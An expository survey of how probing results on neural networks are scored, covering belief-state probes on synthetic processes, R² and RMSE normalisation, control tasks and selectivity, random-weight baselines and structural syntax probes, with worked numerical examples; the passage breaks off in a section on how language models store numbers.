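Some sources are simple to predict, but no hidden Markov model with a finite number of states can generate them. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, introduced one called the Bloch Walk. It has four tokens, and repeated measurements of a single qubit (the basic unit of quantum memory) would produce the same statistics. The ideal observer's belief is a point in a disc, so two numbers specify it. They also used the Moon process, which no finite quantum system can generate but a more general three-dimensional model can. The networks were ordinary transformers and recurrent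 networks (which read one token at a time and carry a memory forward), running on ordinary computers.

For each network, Riechers and colleagues fitted a linear probe from the activations of all four layers to the belief states of the minimal generator, the smallest model that produces the data. For comparison, they fitted another probe to the belief states of a Markov-order-3 approximation, in which the next token depends only on the last three. The Bloch Walk has four tokens, so its approximation has 64 states, one for each possible sequence of three tokens. They chose this approximation because each layer of the network had 64 units, enough to store its belief states.

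The RMSE was lower for the minimal generator than for the rival on every process. Riechers and colleagues calculated it by summing the squared errors over all of a target's coordinates, averaging over contexts weighted by their probability, and taking the square root. But the two targets differ in variance and number of coordinates, so equal RMSEs don't mean equally good fits. We calculated the null predictor's RMSE on each target for the Bloch Walk, for contexts of one to eight tokens.

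| Our calculation for the Bloch Walk | Minimal generator's beliefs | 64-state rival's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Null predictor's RMSE, errors summed over coordinates | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Null predictor's RMSE, errors averaged over coordinates | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| R² of a probe with a summed RMSE of 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Highest possible R² if the activations hold only the other target | 0.66 | Under 0.05 |

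From the third token on, the rival's belief puts all its probability on one state, so the target is one-hot and the null predictor's squared error is close to 1. The belief about the qubit starts at the centre of the disc and moves outwards slowly, with a mean squared distance from the centre of 0.08 after one token and 0.43 after eight.

A lower RMSE for the minimal generator is weak evidence, because even the null predictor has a lower RMSE on that target than on the rival's. If errors were averaged over coordinates, the null predictor's RMSE would instead be lower on the rival's target, by a factor of more than three.

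The last row of the table shows a problem that R² doesn't solve. If a network stored only the rival's beliefs, which amounts to remembering the last three tokens, a linear probe could still predict the qubit beliefs with an R² of 0.66, because recent tokens largely determine them. If the network instead stored only the two numbers for the qubit, a probe for the rival's beliefs would have an R² of less than 0.05, because two numbers can capture very little of a target that varies about equally in 63 directions. A moderately good R² for the minimal generator would therefore be compatible with either interpretation.

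Riechers and colleagues report two other helpful scores. One divides the RMSE by the RMSE of an untrained network of the same kind. For the Bloch Walk, this relative error on the minimal generator's beliefs fell by more than 80% within the first 20 to 40 epochs, while the relative error on the rival's beliefs stayed high. An 80% fall in RMSE is a 96% fall in squared error. Riechers and colleagues fitted and scored the probe on the same contexts, so its error on the untrained network can't have been larger than the null predictor's. The trained network's R² on the minimal generator's beliefs must therefore have been at least 0.96, well above the 0.66 that remembering three tokens would allow.

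For the other score, they calculated the cosine similarity between the two beliefs for every pair of contexts, first with the true beliefs and then with the decoded ones, and compared the two sets of similarities. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors but not on their lengths.

| Process | R² of cosine similarities, minimal generator | R² of cosine similarities, rival |
|---|---|---|
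| Mess3 | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.50 to 0.88 |
| Bloch Walk | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.42 to 0.56 |
| Moon | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.36 |

When the fit is near-perfect, the error is small compared with the null predictor's error, the untrained network's error or any other sensible reference. The claim that these networks represent the minimal generator's beliefs is therefore secure whichever reference is used to normalise the error.

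The intermediate scores are much harder to interpret. The 64-state rival's true cosine similarities are nearly all 0 or 1, with about one pair in 64 at 1, so an R² of 0.5 on them isn't comparable with an R² of 0.5 on the smoothly varying similarities of the qubit beliefs. On Mess3, where nobody doubts that the network stores the three-state beliefs, the rival still scored as high as 0.88. The scores show that the networks fit the rival's beliefs imperfectly, but not how much the activations retain about the last three tokens beyond what the minimal beliefs require.

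### Two targets that a linear probe can hardly tell apart

Even a near-perfect fit can't distinguish between rival targets that are almost the same. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) faced this problem when they asked how a transformer calculates its beliefs.

The formula for updating a belief works through the tokens in order, and each step needs the result of the previous one. Attention, the part of a transformer that gathers information from earlier tokens, instead handles all the tokens at once and adds up their contributions. Piotrowski and colleagues worked out what a belief would look like under this constraint. Let $\pi$ be the belief before any tokens, $z_s$ the token at position $s$, and $S_d$ the hidden state at the current position $d$. The constrained belief is

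$$\pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \left[ \Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \pi \right].$$

Each token adds the correction an observer would make after seeing that token alone. In Mess3, the correction shrinks by a factor of $1 - 3x$ with each step back in the sequence, where $x$ is the probability of moving to a particular other state.

The main example has $x = 0.15$, so the factor is 0.55, and each state emits its most likely token with probability 0.6. After the tokens a and b, full updating gives a belief of (0.316, 0.513, 0.171), and constrained updating gives (0.347, 0.527, 0.127). We calculated how well a linear probe could predict the full beliefs from activations that held only the constrained ones. Its R² would be 0.99 for contexts of two tokens and 0.98 for contexts of three. A researcher who probed for full beliefs just after the attention step and got 0.98 could easily conclude that the network had already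 computed them.

Piotrowski and colleagues base their claim on plots rather than a regression score. They trained single-layer transformers and plotted the activations along their principal components at two points in the layer. Just after attention, the plot resembled the fractal of constrained beliefs. After the next block, which processes each position separately, it resembled the fractal of full beliefs. Principal components depend only on the activations, so they can't be fitted to a target shape, as a probe might be. But the comparison is by eye, and a two-dimensional plot omits some of the variance. In the main example, the first two components hold 89% of the variance just after attention and only 77% at the end of the layer.

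The attention weights provide firmer evidence because testing them requires no probe and no choice of target variance. If attention calculates the constrained belief, the weight on a token should shrink with each step back by the factor $1 - 3x$, which is fixed by the settings of the source. The measured weights followed this pattern closely. When $x$ is larger than 1/3, the factor is negative and the corrections should alternate in sign, but attention weights can't be negative. In the theory, this is why networks with one attention head (a unit that computes its own set of weights) learned an incomplete set of beliefs in this range. Adding a second head fixed the problem. In one mismatch with the theory, the vectors that represent the tokens at the first two positions had the opposite sign to the one predicted.

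### Joint beliefs and factored beliefs

One source can contain several independent processes. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks. At each step, the five outputs together determined one of 432 tokens, and nothing in the token showed that it had parts.

An ideal predictor can keep track of such a source in two ways:

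- A joint belief covers every combination of the five parts. Each part needs three numbers, so the joint belief has $3^5 = 243$ coordinates. One constraint on their total leaves 242 dimensions in which it can vary.
- A factored belief keeps a separate belief for each part. Each varies in two dimensions, so all five need only 10.

When the parts are independent, as here, the two contain the same information, because multiplying the five separate beliefs gives the joint one.

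Shai and colleagues accurately recovered all five separate beliefs with linear probes, but this would have happened under either hypothesis. Suppose there are two parts with two states each, and the joint belief is $(p_{11}, p_{12}, p_{21}, p_{22})$. The probability that the first part is in its first state is $p_{11} + p_{12}$, which is a weighted sum of the joint coordinates. The same holds for any number of parts, so a linear probe could read every separate belief from a network that stored only the joint one. They note that accurate decoding doesn't imply that the parts occupy separate directions in the activations.

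Raw squared error would badly skew a comparison between probing for the parts' beliefs and probing for the joint belief. Suppose there are five independent parts with three states each, every part's mean belief is uniform, and the squares of its three probabilities add up to 0.4 on average. (For the Mess3 processes in this experiment, they add up to 0.44 after one token.) The null predictor's squared error is the average squared length of the target minus the squared length of its mean. For one part, this is $0.4 - 1/3 = 0.067$. The squared length of a joint belief is the product of the squared lengths of its parts, so its null error is $0.4^5 - (1/3)^5 = 0.0102 - 0.0041$, or about 0.006.

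Before the network has learned anything, the joint hypothesis therefore has an error 11 times smaller than the alternative's. If we averaged the errors over coordinates (243 for the joint hypothesis, 3 for the alternative) instead of summing them, the factor would be almost 900.

Now suppose that the network in fact stores the five separate beliefs, with some noise, and nothing else:

| Our toy calculation | Joint belief | Belief about one part |
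|---|---|---|
| Null predictor's squared error | 0.0061 | 0.0667 |
| Probe's squared error | 0.0024 | 0.0067 |
| Probe's R² | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The joint target has the lower squared error even though the network doesn't store joint beliefs. R² ranks the targets correctly here, but the joint target still scores 0.60, which is surprisingly high for the wrong hypothesis. It scores this high because a linear probe can capture the share of the joint belief that depends on one part at a time, even though it can't multiply the separate beliefs together. That share is 67% of the variance, and noise lowers the score to 0.60.

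Shai and colleagues decided between the hypotheses by examining the activations rather than the target. They counted the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance in the last layer's activations. The factored hypothesis predicts 10. The joint hypothesis predicts 135 rather than 242 because some directions vary very little. The count started at around 100 in the untrained network and settled at 11.

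The network had 120 activations per layer, too few to hold a joint belief in full, but a repeat of the experiment with 480 also favored the factored form. In another test, one part was varied at a time while the others were held fixed. The dimensions needed for each part added up to 14, against 12 for all the parts together, so the parts occupy nearly separate directions.

Counting dimensions weights directions by their variance, so it would miss information about combinations of parts if a network stored it at a small scale, in many directions that together hold less than 5% of the variance. The count is also less clear-cut in other architectures. A recurrent network with 64 units needed about 16 components, which fits neither prediction exactly but is far closer to 10 than to 135.

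Shai and colleagues also applied this count to networks trained on data that the factored form cannot represent without losing information. They created the data by replacing some tokens at random, which makes the beliefs about different parts depend on each other. The networks still collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, even when half the tokens were noise. At the higher noise levels, the networks later expanded into more dimensions and made better predictions. The researchers take this to mean that transformers have a built-in bias toward the factored form. Their evidence is the order of these changes during training, which no probe score taken at the end could show.

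### Agents that respond to each other

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, extended this work to parts that influence each other. In their basic set-up, two simple random agents take turns, and each agent's output is the other's next input. They proved that the belief about the whole system still splits into a separate belief for each agent if the observer sees both agents' outputs and starts with independent beliefs about them. They then trained transformers on the outputs and fitted linear probes on 80% of the sequences. On the other 20%, the R² was at least 0.992 for both agents.

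This score would stay high under any normalisation, but an earlier stage of the same experiments shows why a merely good R² needs a baseline. When the agents swapped roles, probes on the untrained network already had an R² of at least 0.83, because random weights preserve a good deal of information about which tokens appeared and where, and recent tokens carry a lot of information about an agent's state. Training raised the R² to at least 0.998. A rise from 0.83 to 0.998 cuts the share of variance left unexplained from 17% to 0.2%, though it looks small on a scale from 0 to 1. Ehrlich and colleagues plot this unexplained share, which fell by a factor of 40 to 280 across their runs. When they shuffled the beliefs between sequences, it stayed near 100% throughout.

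As with the independent processes, the R² can't show that the network keeps the agents' beliefs separate, so the claim again depends on counting dimensions. The test uses a version of the game of telephone, in which each agent passes its output to the next. With three, four and five agents, joint beliefs would need 19, 52 and 124 components to hold 95% of the variance. The trained networks stayed within one component of the number needed for separate beliefs, while joint beliefs would need 2.5 to 11 times as many.

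In another experiment, they hid one agent's outputs from the network. According to the theory, the beliefs about the two agents then become entangled, and the ideal belief state grows from 8 dimensions to about 22. The networks needed 27 components on average with one agent hidden and 16 with both visible, and the count was higher with an agent hidden in all ten comparisons. The count clearly rose, as predicted, but 16 is twice the predicted 8. It is therefore more useful for telling which of two representations is larger than for measuring the exact size of either.

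To test whether the network uses these beliefs, Ehrlich and colleagues changed its activations to encode a different belief about one agent, then compared its next prediction with that of an ideal observer holding that belief. This intervention closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original prediction and the ideal observer's, though it did not work for every process they tried.

The intervention worked only after the researchers stopped using the directions found by their probes. A probe for beliefs sometimes relied on directions that had little variance and little effect on the output. A regression that predicts activations from beliefs, which is also the basis of reverse R², worked better. The directions that best decoded an agent's belief had an average overlap of only 0.05 with the directions that best changed it, on a scale where 0 means that the two sets of directions are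 perpendicular and 1 means that one contains the other.

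## Accuracy, selectivity and random baselines

Belief states are lists of numbers, but many probes of language models predict categories, such as a word's part of speech, and are usually scored by accuracy. An accuracy of 90% can be excellent or uninformative, depending on how common each class is and how much of the task the probe could have learned by itself.

### Common and rare classes

Suppose 100 of 1,000 test words are verbs, and a probe has to identify them. Probe A finds 10 of the verbs and labels no other words as verbs. Probe B finds 80 but also labels 110 other words as verbs.

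| | Verbs found | False alarms | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null predictor (never answers "verb") | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0.47 |
| Probe A | 10 | 0 | 91% | 0.57 |
| Probe B | 80 | 110 | 87% | 0.74 |

Probe A is more accurate than probe B, which is less accurate than the null predictor, but probe B has the higher macro-F1. A class's F1 score is twice the number of words correctly given that label, divided by the sum of the number of times the probe used the label and the number of words that belong to the class. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of these scores over classes, so verbs count as much as all other words together. The two probes could have identical weights and differ only in the cut-off for answering "verb", in which case the activations are equally informative in both rows.

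Probe B also scores higher on balanced accuracy, the average share of each class that a probe classifies correctly, by 84% to 55%. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses this metric when probing language models for concepts from social psychology.

Class balance matters even more when the targets differ. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) probed the language model GPT-2 for several linguistic properties. Their simplest probe, a logistic regression, reached 81.2% accuracy at judging whether two expressions refer to the same thing and 71.3% at identifying the type of phrase a group of words forms. But the null predictor scores 78.3% on the first task and 35.7% on the second. The probe therefore removed 13% of the null predictor's errors on the first task and 55% on the second, which reverses the ranking by accuracy.

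### Networks that were never trained

Applying the same probe to an untrained network with random weights gives a stricter baseline than the null predictor. Probes on untrained networks did well in the experiments with agents that swapped roles, and they can do surprisingly well with categories too.

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained nonlinear probes to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. They compared language models with an untrained network of a similar design, and with autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input sentence. They also varied how much labelled data the probes received.

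| Share of the probe's training data | Untrained network, first layer | One of the autoencoders, first layer | Best language model | Each word's most common tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.8% | 93.1% | 97.0% | 89.9% |
| 10% | 90.6% | 90.3% | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| 1% | 74.5% | 82.3% | 94.8% | 81.8% |

With all the data, the language model leads the untrained network by only 3 points, though this still halves the errors. With 1% of the data, it leads by 20 points, and the autoencoder goes from slightly worse than the untrained network to almost 8 points better. The untrained network also falls below the lookup table in the last column, which uses only the word itself.

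Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of data memorises combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. They trained probes to identify the neighbouring words from the activations, and these probes were more accurate on untrained networks than on any trained one. Untrained networks therefore preserve the words well, and a probe with enough examples can learn the tagging by itself. A probe needs far fewer examples to learn the tags from a trained network, but measuring accuracy only with the full dataset largely hides this difference.

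### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring the memorisation directly. Their control task for part-of-speech tagging works as follows:

1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the context. "Run" might count as a preposition in every sentence.
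3. Train a new probe of the same kind on the same activations to predict these labels, and measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.
4. Subtract this control accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the selectivity.

Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. It can do this for words that appeared in the training sentences, but has to guess for the rest.

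Hewitt and Liang applied this to ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two layers that take context into account. Their baseline was an untrained network running on ELMo's word vectors. These are the results for a linear probe:

| Activations | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
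| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The first layer scores 0.6 points higher than the second on accuracy but 5.4 points lower on selectivity. The comparison with the untrained network also depends on the metric. With a linear probe, the second layer beats the untrained network by only 0.3 points on accuracy but by 10.8 on selectivity. With a nonlinear probe, its accuracy is 0.1 points below the untrained network's.

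Hewitt and Liang argue that knowing a word helps to guess its part of speech, and that words are easier to recognise in the first layer. The first layer's small lead in accuracy could therefore come from word identity rather than from any representation of parts of speech. They left open which layer represents parts of speech better, and this can't be determined from their numbers. The second layer is more selective only because its control accuracy is lower, which shows that less information about word identity is accessible there, but not that more information about parts of speech is.

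The result also depends on the task and the probe. Hewitt and Liang tested how well probes predict which word in a sentence each word depends on grammatically. With the simpler of the two probes used for this task, the first layer scored higher than the second on both accuracy (89.7% against 84.5%) and selectivity (6.7 against 6.2). With a nonlinear probe, the first layer was still more accurate, but the second was more selective. Hewitt and Liang describe the second layer as more selective with every probe, which doesn't match their figures for the simpler probe.

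Selectivity is easier to interpret when the activations stay the same and only the probe changes. On ELMo's first layer, a nonlinear probe tagged words 0.1 points more accurately than a linear one, but its control accuracy was 92.8%, compared with 71.2% for the linear probe. The nonlinear probe didn't need most of its capacity to predict the real tags. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its accuracy on real tags hardly changed (97.2%), while its control accuracy fell to 80.6%. Dropout, the most popular way to regularize such probes, did not reliably increase selectivity.

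In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) found a similar conflict between two probes for grammatical attributes such as tense. A probe that models each class's activations as a Gaussian distribution was usually more accurate than a linear probe, but the linear probe was more selective once both used enough neurons. They then changed the neurons that each method ranked as most important. The linear probe's neurons were usually better for changing only the intended attribute, for example turning "makes" into "made". This is some support for preferring the more selective probe, though the experiment tested each method's ranking of neurons rather than the probes themselves.

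### Control accuracy also depends on the network

Researchers often interpret selectivity as the part of a probe's accuracy that the probe couldn't have produced by itself. This interpretation assumes that control accuracy reflects only the probe. Li and colleagues tested this assumption after getting a result that surprised them.

"Probing via Prompting" gets labels out of GPT-2 without a separate probe. It puts 200 trainable vectors in front of the input, keeps GPT-2's weights fixed, and reads the label from the model's next-token prediction. The paper compares this method with two ordinary probes, on both GPT-2 and a copy with random weights.

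| Method | Real tags, GPT-2 | Random labels, GPT-2 | Selectivity on GPT-2 | Real tags, random weights | Random labels, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 19.80 | 13.14% | 7.66% |
| Nonlinear probe | 94.01% | 69.58% | 24.43 | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Logistic regression | 89.56% | 48.75% | 40.81 | 38.84% | 35.76% |

Selectivity and the random-weights baseline were supposed to answer the same question, but they disagree about prompting. Prompting ranks worst of the three methods on selectivity because it learns the random labels so well, but best on the random-weights baseline because it scores barely above the null predictor's 12.58% on an untrained network.

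The last column explains the conflict. If control accuracy measured only what a method can memorise, it would be the same on both networks. Instead, it fell for all three methods, and for prompting it fell from 74.48% to 7.66%. A trained network evidently makes words easier to recognise for these methods, so part of the control accuracy belongs to the network. Subtracting it penalises a network for representing words clearly. (ELMo showed the opposite pattern, with the highest control accuracy on the untrained network, so the direction of the effect isn't fixed either.)

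This doesn't prove that the random-weights baseline got the ranking right. Li and colleagues suggest that random weights may act as noise that stops the prompt from learning. If so, prompting could do badly on a random network and still learn much of the task itself on a trained one. Description length, a rival remedy, avoids random labels and measures the effort needed to learn the probe.

Labels tied to words can also be easier to predict than the real target. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed 12 linguistic targets through the training of two Pythia language models. Selectivity was negative throughout training for two targets, a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree and its distance from the word it depends on. This means that the control task, which requires only the word, was easier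 than predicting these targets, which depend heavily on context. The scores for both targets still rose steadily as the models trained.

For targets based on how often words occur together, selectivity was instead higher than the real probe's own R². Wang and colleagues kept the word combinations in the test data out of the training data, so the control probe could not predict their random labels and its R² was negative. Selectivity is the real probe's R² minus the control's, so a negative control R² raises it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, argues that word-based control tasks don't apply when the test words are absent from training.

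In Wang and colleagues' study, these problems hardly affected the main conclusion, which was about when each target became easier to decode. Control scores changed little during training, so subtracting them mostly shifted each curve up or down. Switching from selectivity to raw scores changed the order of events for only two of the 24 combinations of target and model.

### Random labels for individual examples

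Many recent papers use "selectivity" for a different comparison. Barez and colleagues describe a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, without requiring that every occurrence of a word get the same label. If each example has its own random label, memorising the training labels does not help on the test data.

*Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (Kim and Kim, 2026) used such a control to study networks that forecast quantities like electricity use. The main probe targets were properties of short segments of the series, such as whether the variance falls in the lowest or highest quarter, and each target had four equally common classes. In one network, the average accuracy of linear probes rose by 26.71 points across the first layer, and average selectivity rose by 26.70. The two gains are almost identical because control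 accuracy stayed between 25.30% and 25.33%, close to the 25% expected by chance.

Kim and Kim acknowledge that this follows from the design and that their control doesn't measure the probe's capacity. They dealt with capacity by using only linear probes for their main results. Another of their experiments shows why this mattered. On one dataset, a nonlinear probe could identify a segment's variance class with 99.0% accuracy before the first layer had processed it, against 38.9% for a linear probe. The nonlinear probe could recover the raw numbers and calculate the variance itself. With random labels for each example, both probes would score about 25% on the control task, so selectivity would be higher for the nonlinear probe (about 74 points, against 14 for the linear probe), even though it does more of the computation itself.

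Their control can also fail to correct for class imbalance. One task was to predict which of four frequency bands was strongest, and the same band was strongest so often that a probe on the network's input layer only matched the null predictor. The probe's selectivity was still 68.3, because the random labels were spread evenly over the four classes. Hewitt and Liang avoided this problem by drawing random labels in the same proportions as the real ones.

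Shuffling the real labels also preserves their proportions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole sequences of labels between inputs, which keeps any pattern that depends on position. In a task with a baseline of 50%, the control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes were almost perfect. This result rules out a leak from position or class frequency, but again provides little evidence about what the probe can compute.

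A control can isolate a single shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying activations from a chain of reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying works more often from early positions in the chain, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control gives every position a fixed random label, much as Hewitt and Liang did for words. Another shuffles the real labels among examples from the same position. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn only each position's success rate, so a probe trained on the real labels can beat it only by telling successes from failures at the same position.

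A control of this kind is most useful when the metric makes high scores too easy to get. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained nonlinear probes to name the usual colour of an object, and counted an answer as correct if it was among the probe's ten highest-scoring words. The probes scored at least 82% on all six language models tested. But there are few common colour words, so a probe can include most of them in its top ten whatever the object is. Probes with shuffled labels did about as well or better, for example 88% against 82% on one version of Llama. The high scores were therefore no evidence that the models encode colour. The controls did not show that colour is absent either, because reading out the activations with some of the models' own output weights recovered it fairly often.

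A probe's difference from its control should also be judged against how much the control's scores vary. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares probes with random labels and with random directions in the activations. These two controls differ more in the spread of their scores than in their averages, so the paper divides each difference by the spread of the control's scores. A 5-point lead is strong evidence if repeated controls vary by 1 point, but weak evidence if they vary by 10.

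### Random targets for regression

For numerical targets, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, divided by the control score instead of subtracting it. They shuffled the target values, trained the same kind of probe on them, averaged its error over ten shuffles, and defined

$$\text{probe error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on the real target}}{\text{error on the shuffled target}} .$$

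With squared error, this is close to R². A probe trained on shuffled values has learned nothing about the test values, so its predictions have an expected correlation of zero with them. Setting $r = 0$ in the earlier formula for squared error gives

$$\text{control MSE} = s_{\text{target}}^2 + s_{\text{pred}}^2 + (m_{\text{pred}} - m_{\text{target}})^2 .$$

If a strong penalty keeps the control probe's predictions near the mean, the last two terms almost vanish, so the control error is close to the target's variance and probe error reduction is close to R². If the control probe overfits, its predictions vary and the control error grows, which makes the real probe look better. In the earlier example with 4,096 activations and 5,000 examples, a probe trained on noise had a held-out R² of about −4.5, so its error was about 5.5 times the variance. Against that control, a real probe that only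 matched the null predictor would have a probe error reduction of $1 - 1/5.5$, or about 0.82.

This problem affected one of Liétard and colleagues' comparisons. They used linear probes with a penalty on the weights to predict countries' populations from six sets of activations or word vectors. The table shows the sets with the lowest and highest errors.

| Source of the activations | Squared error, real populations | Squared error, shuffled populations | Probe error reduction |
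|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec (fixed word vectors) | 22,112 | 17,810 | −0.242 |
| GPT-2 | 32,130 | 51,171 | 0.372 |

Probe error reduction ranks GPT-2 first and Word2Vec last among the six models, although GPT-2 has the highest squared error and Word2Vec the lowest. R² would rank the models in the same order as squared error, because the countries and their populations are the same for every model. Liétard and colleagues noticed that GPT-2's large control error had made its score an outlier.

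The control errors also suggest that none of these six probes worked. On average, a probe trained on shuffled populations can't do better than the null predictor, so the variance of the populations is unlikely to be much above 17,810. All six probes had larger errors than that on the real populations. This implies that every R² was negative and that GPT-2's was around −0.8 or lower.

The choice between raw error and probe error reduction makes little difference when the control errors are similar. For nonlinear probes that predicted the location of cities, the average control error was between 7,825 and 8,057 kilometres for all six sources, and both metrics ranked the sources in the same order.

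Dividing the error rates instead of subtracting them would also have changed the ELMo result. The linear probe's error rate on real tags was 2.8% for the first layer and 3.4% for the second, against 28.8% and 34.8% on random labels. The second layer leads by 5.4 points in selectivity, but the probe error reduction is 0.90 for both layers.

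## Exact recovery against correlation in syntax trees and numbers

A part-of-speech probe's label for each word is either right or wrong, but a probe for syntax trees or numbers can also be close. It can get the rough layout of a sentence's tree right while misplacing many of the links, or estimate that a number is about 400 when it is 397. Correlation gives credit for these near misses and exact recovery does not, so one hypothesis about the activations can score higher on correlation while another scores higher on exact recovery.

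### The structural probe

In a dependency tree, every word except the root links to the word it depends on. In "the dog chased a cat", "dog" and "cat" depend on "chased", "the" depends on "dog", and "a" depends on "cat". The syntactic distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "dog" and "cat" are 2 apart and "the" and "cat" are 3 apart.

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether the activations of a language model contain whole trees of this kind. Like the distance probe for brackets, theirs uses a learned matrix $B$ to turn the activations $h_i$ of each word into a point $Bh_i$. Training adjusts $B$ so that the squared distances between points match the syntactic distances $d(i,j)$, by minimising

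$$\sum_{\text{sentences}} \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| d(i,j) - \|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2 \right| ,$$

where $n$ is the number of words in the sentence. They scored the result in two ways:

- The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) measures exact recovery of links. It joins the words into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance, called the minimum spanning tree, and gives the share of links that match the true tree.
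- The distance Spearman score (DSpr) measures preserved order. It is the rank correlation between a word's predicted and true distances to the other words in its sentence, averaged over sentences of 5 to 50 words.

Perfect distances get the top score on both metrics, but imperfect distances can score very differently on the two. Suppose each word in a 20-word sentence depends on the one before it, so the tree is a chain with 19 links.

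| Predicted distances | UUAS | DSpr |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for every linked pair, 2 for every other pair | 100% | 0.52 |
| Those of a chain with words 1 and 2 swapped, 3 and 4 swapped, and so on | 53% | 0.94 |

The predictions in the top row identify every link but give no information about how far apart unlinked words are. Those in the bottom row get 9 of the 19 links wrong, but no distance is off by more than 2.

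In Hewitt and Manning's own results, the two scores mostly agreed:

| Activations or baseline | UUAS | DSpr |
|---|---|---|
| Each word simply linked to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 |
| Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0% | 0.83 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 0.87 |

The ranking of layers 15 and 16 of BERT-large, a 2018 language model, depends on whether they are scored by exact recovery or correlation, but the differences are tiny. The trained networks score well above the baselines on both measures.

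The baselines also help with reading newer results. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) reports a peak DSpr of 0.65 to 0.76 and a UUAS of 56% to 67% for 13 language models. These figures come from a different collection of sentences, so they aren't directly comparable with the table. Still, an untrained network reached a DSpr of 0.73 on Hewitt and Manning's data, so a correlation of about 0.7 isn't impressive by itself. (The 2026 paper's main conclusions compare different sentences using the same probe, so they don't depend on its overall quality.)

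UUAS remains the usual score for these probes, according to *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026), which also calculates it separately for each grammatical relation. UUAS does not measure the direction or type of each link. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore also uses an extension called the Polar Probe, which predicts both.

### A probe and a parser trade places

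*A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) compares the structural probe with a parser that learns the same kind of matrix $B$ with a different training objective. The parser's loss is the total predicted length of the true tree minus that of the minimum spanning tree. The loss is zero when the true tree is the shortest one, so the parser only has to place linked words near each other and other words further apart. The top row of the worked example would give a loss of zero.

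They trained both on the last layer of multilingual BERT, using up to 12,000 sentences in each of nine languages: Arabic, Basque, Czech, English, Finnish, Japanese, Korean, Tamil and Turkish.

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| UUAS | Parser ahead in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English |
| DSpr | Structural probe ahead in all nine |
| DSpr, with distances recalculated from the predicted trees | Parser ahead by 0.0006 on average |

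For the last row, they built each predicted tree and counted the links between each pair of words. This removed nearly all of the structural probe's lead, even in Japanese and Arabic, where the parser had done particularly badly. Much of the parser's low DSpr therefore came from the form of its output, since distances that only mark pairs of words as near or far can encode a tree but don't rank all the pairs.

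Hall Maudslay and colleagues found the reversal unsurprising, because each method did best on the score closest to its training objective. They tentatively recommend UUAS because it is better understood and because they suspect that getting distances from a good tree is easier than getting a good tree from distances. They also argue that anyone who proposes a new metric has to show why it is worthwhile.

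But Hewitt and Manning had given a reason for wanting distances. They expected a more complex probe to parse better, but designed theirs to test a stricter hypothesis, that the distances between all pairs of words are a property of the whole activation space. DSpr on the raw distances tests that hypothesis more directly than UUAS, which is too lenient because distances that only distinguish near from far can score well. UUAS is the better test of the weaker claim that a simple probe can recover the tree. On that claim, the parser's 11-point lead in English means the structural probe had underestimated how much syntax is accessible in BERT.

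### Three accounts of how language models store numbers

Researchers disagree about numbers partly because each group has tested its own hypothesis with its own score.

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave Llama-2 and Mistral-7B addition questions containing numbers of 2 to 10 digits, with 1,000 questions for each length. A ridge probe predicted the base-2 logarithm of a number from the activations at its last digit. "Linearly" in the title refers to the probe, since the target was logarithmic. Correlation and R² were high in every layer, and a nonlinear probe had no clear advantage. But after converting the predictions back into numbers, the researchers found that fewer than half were within 1% of the true value in every layer.

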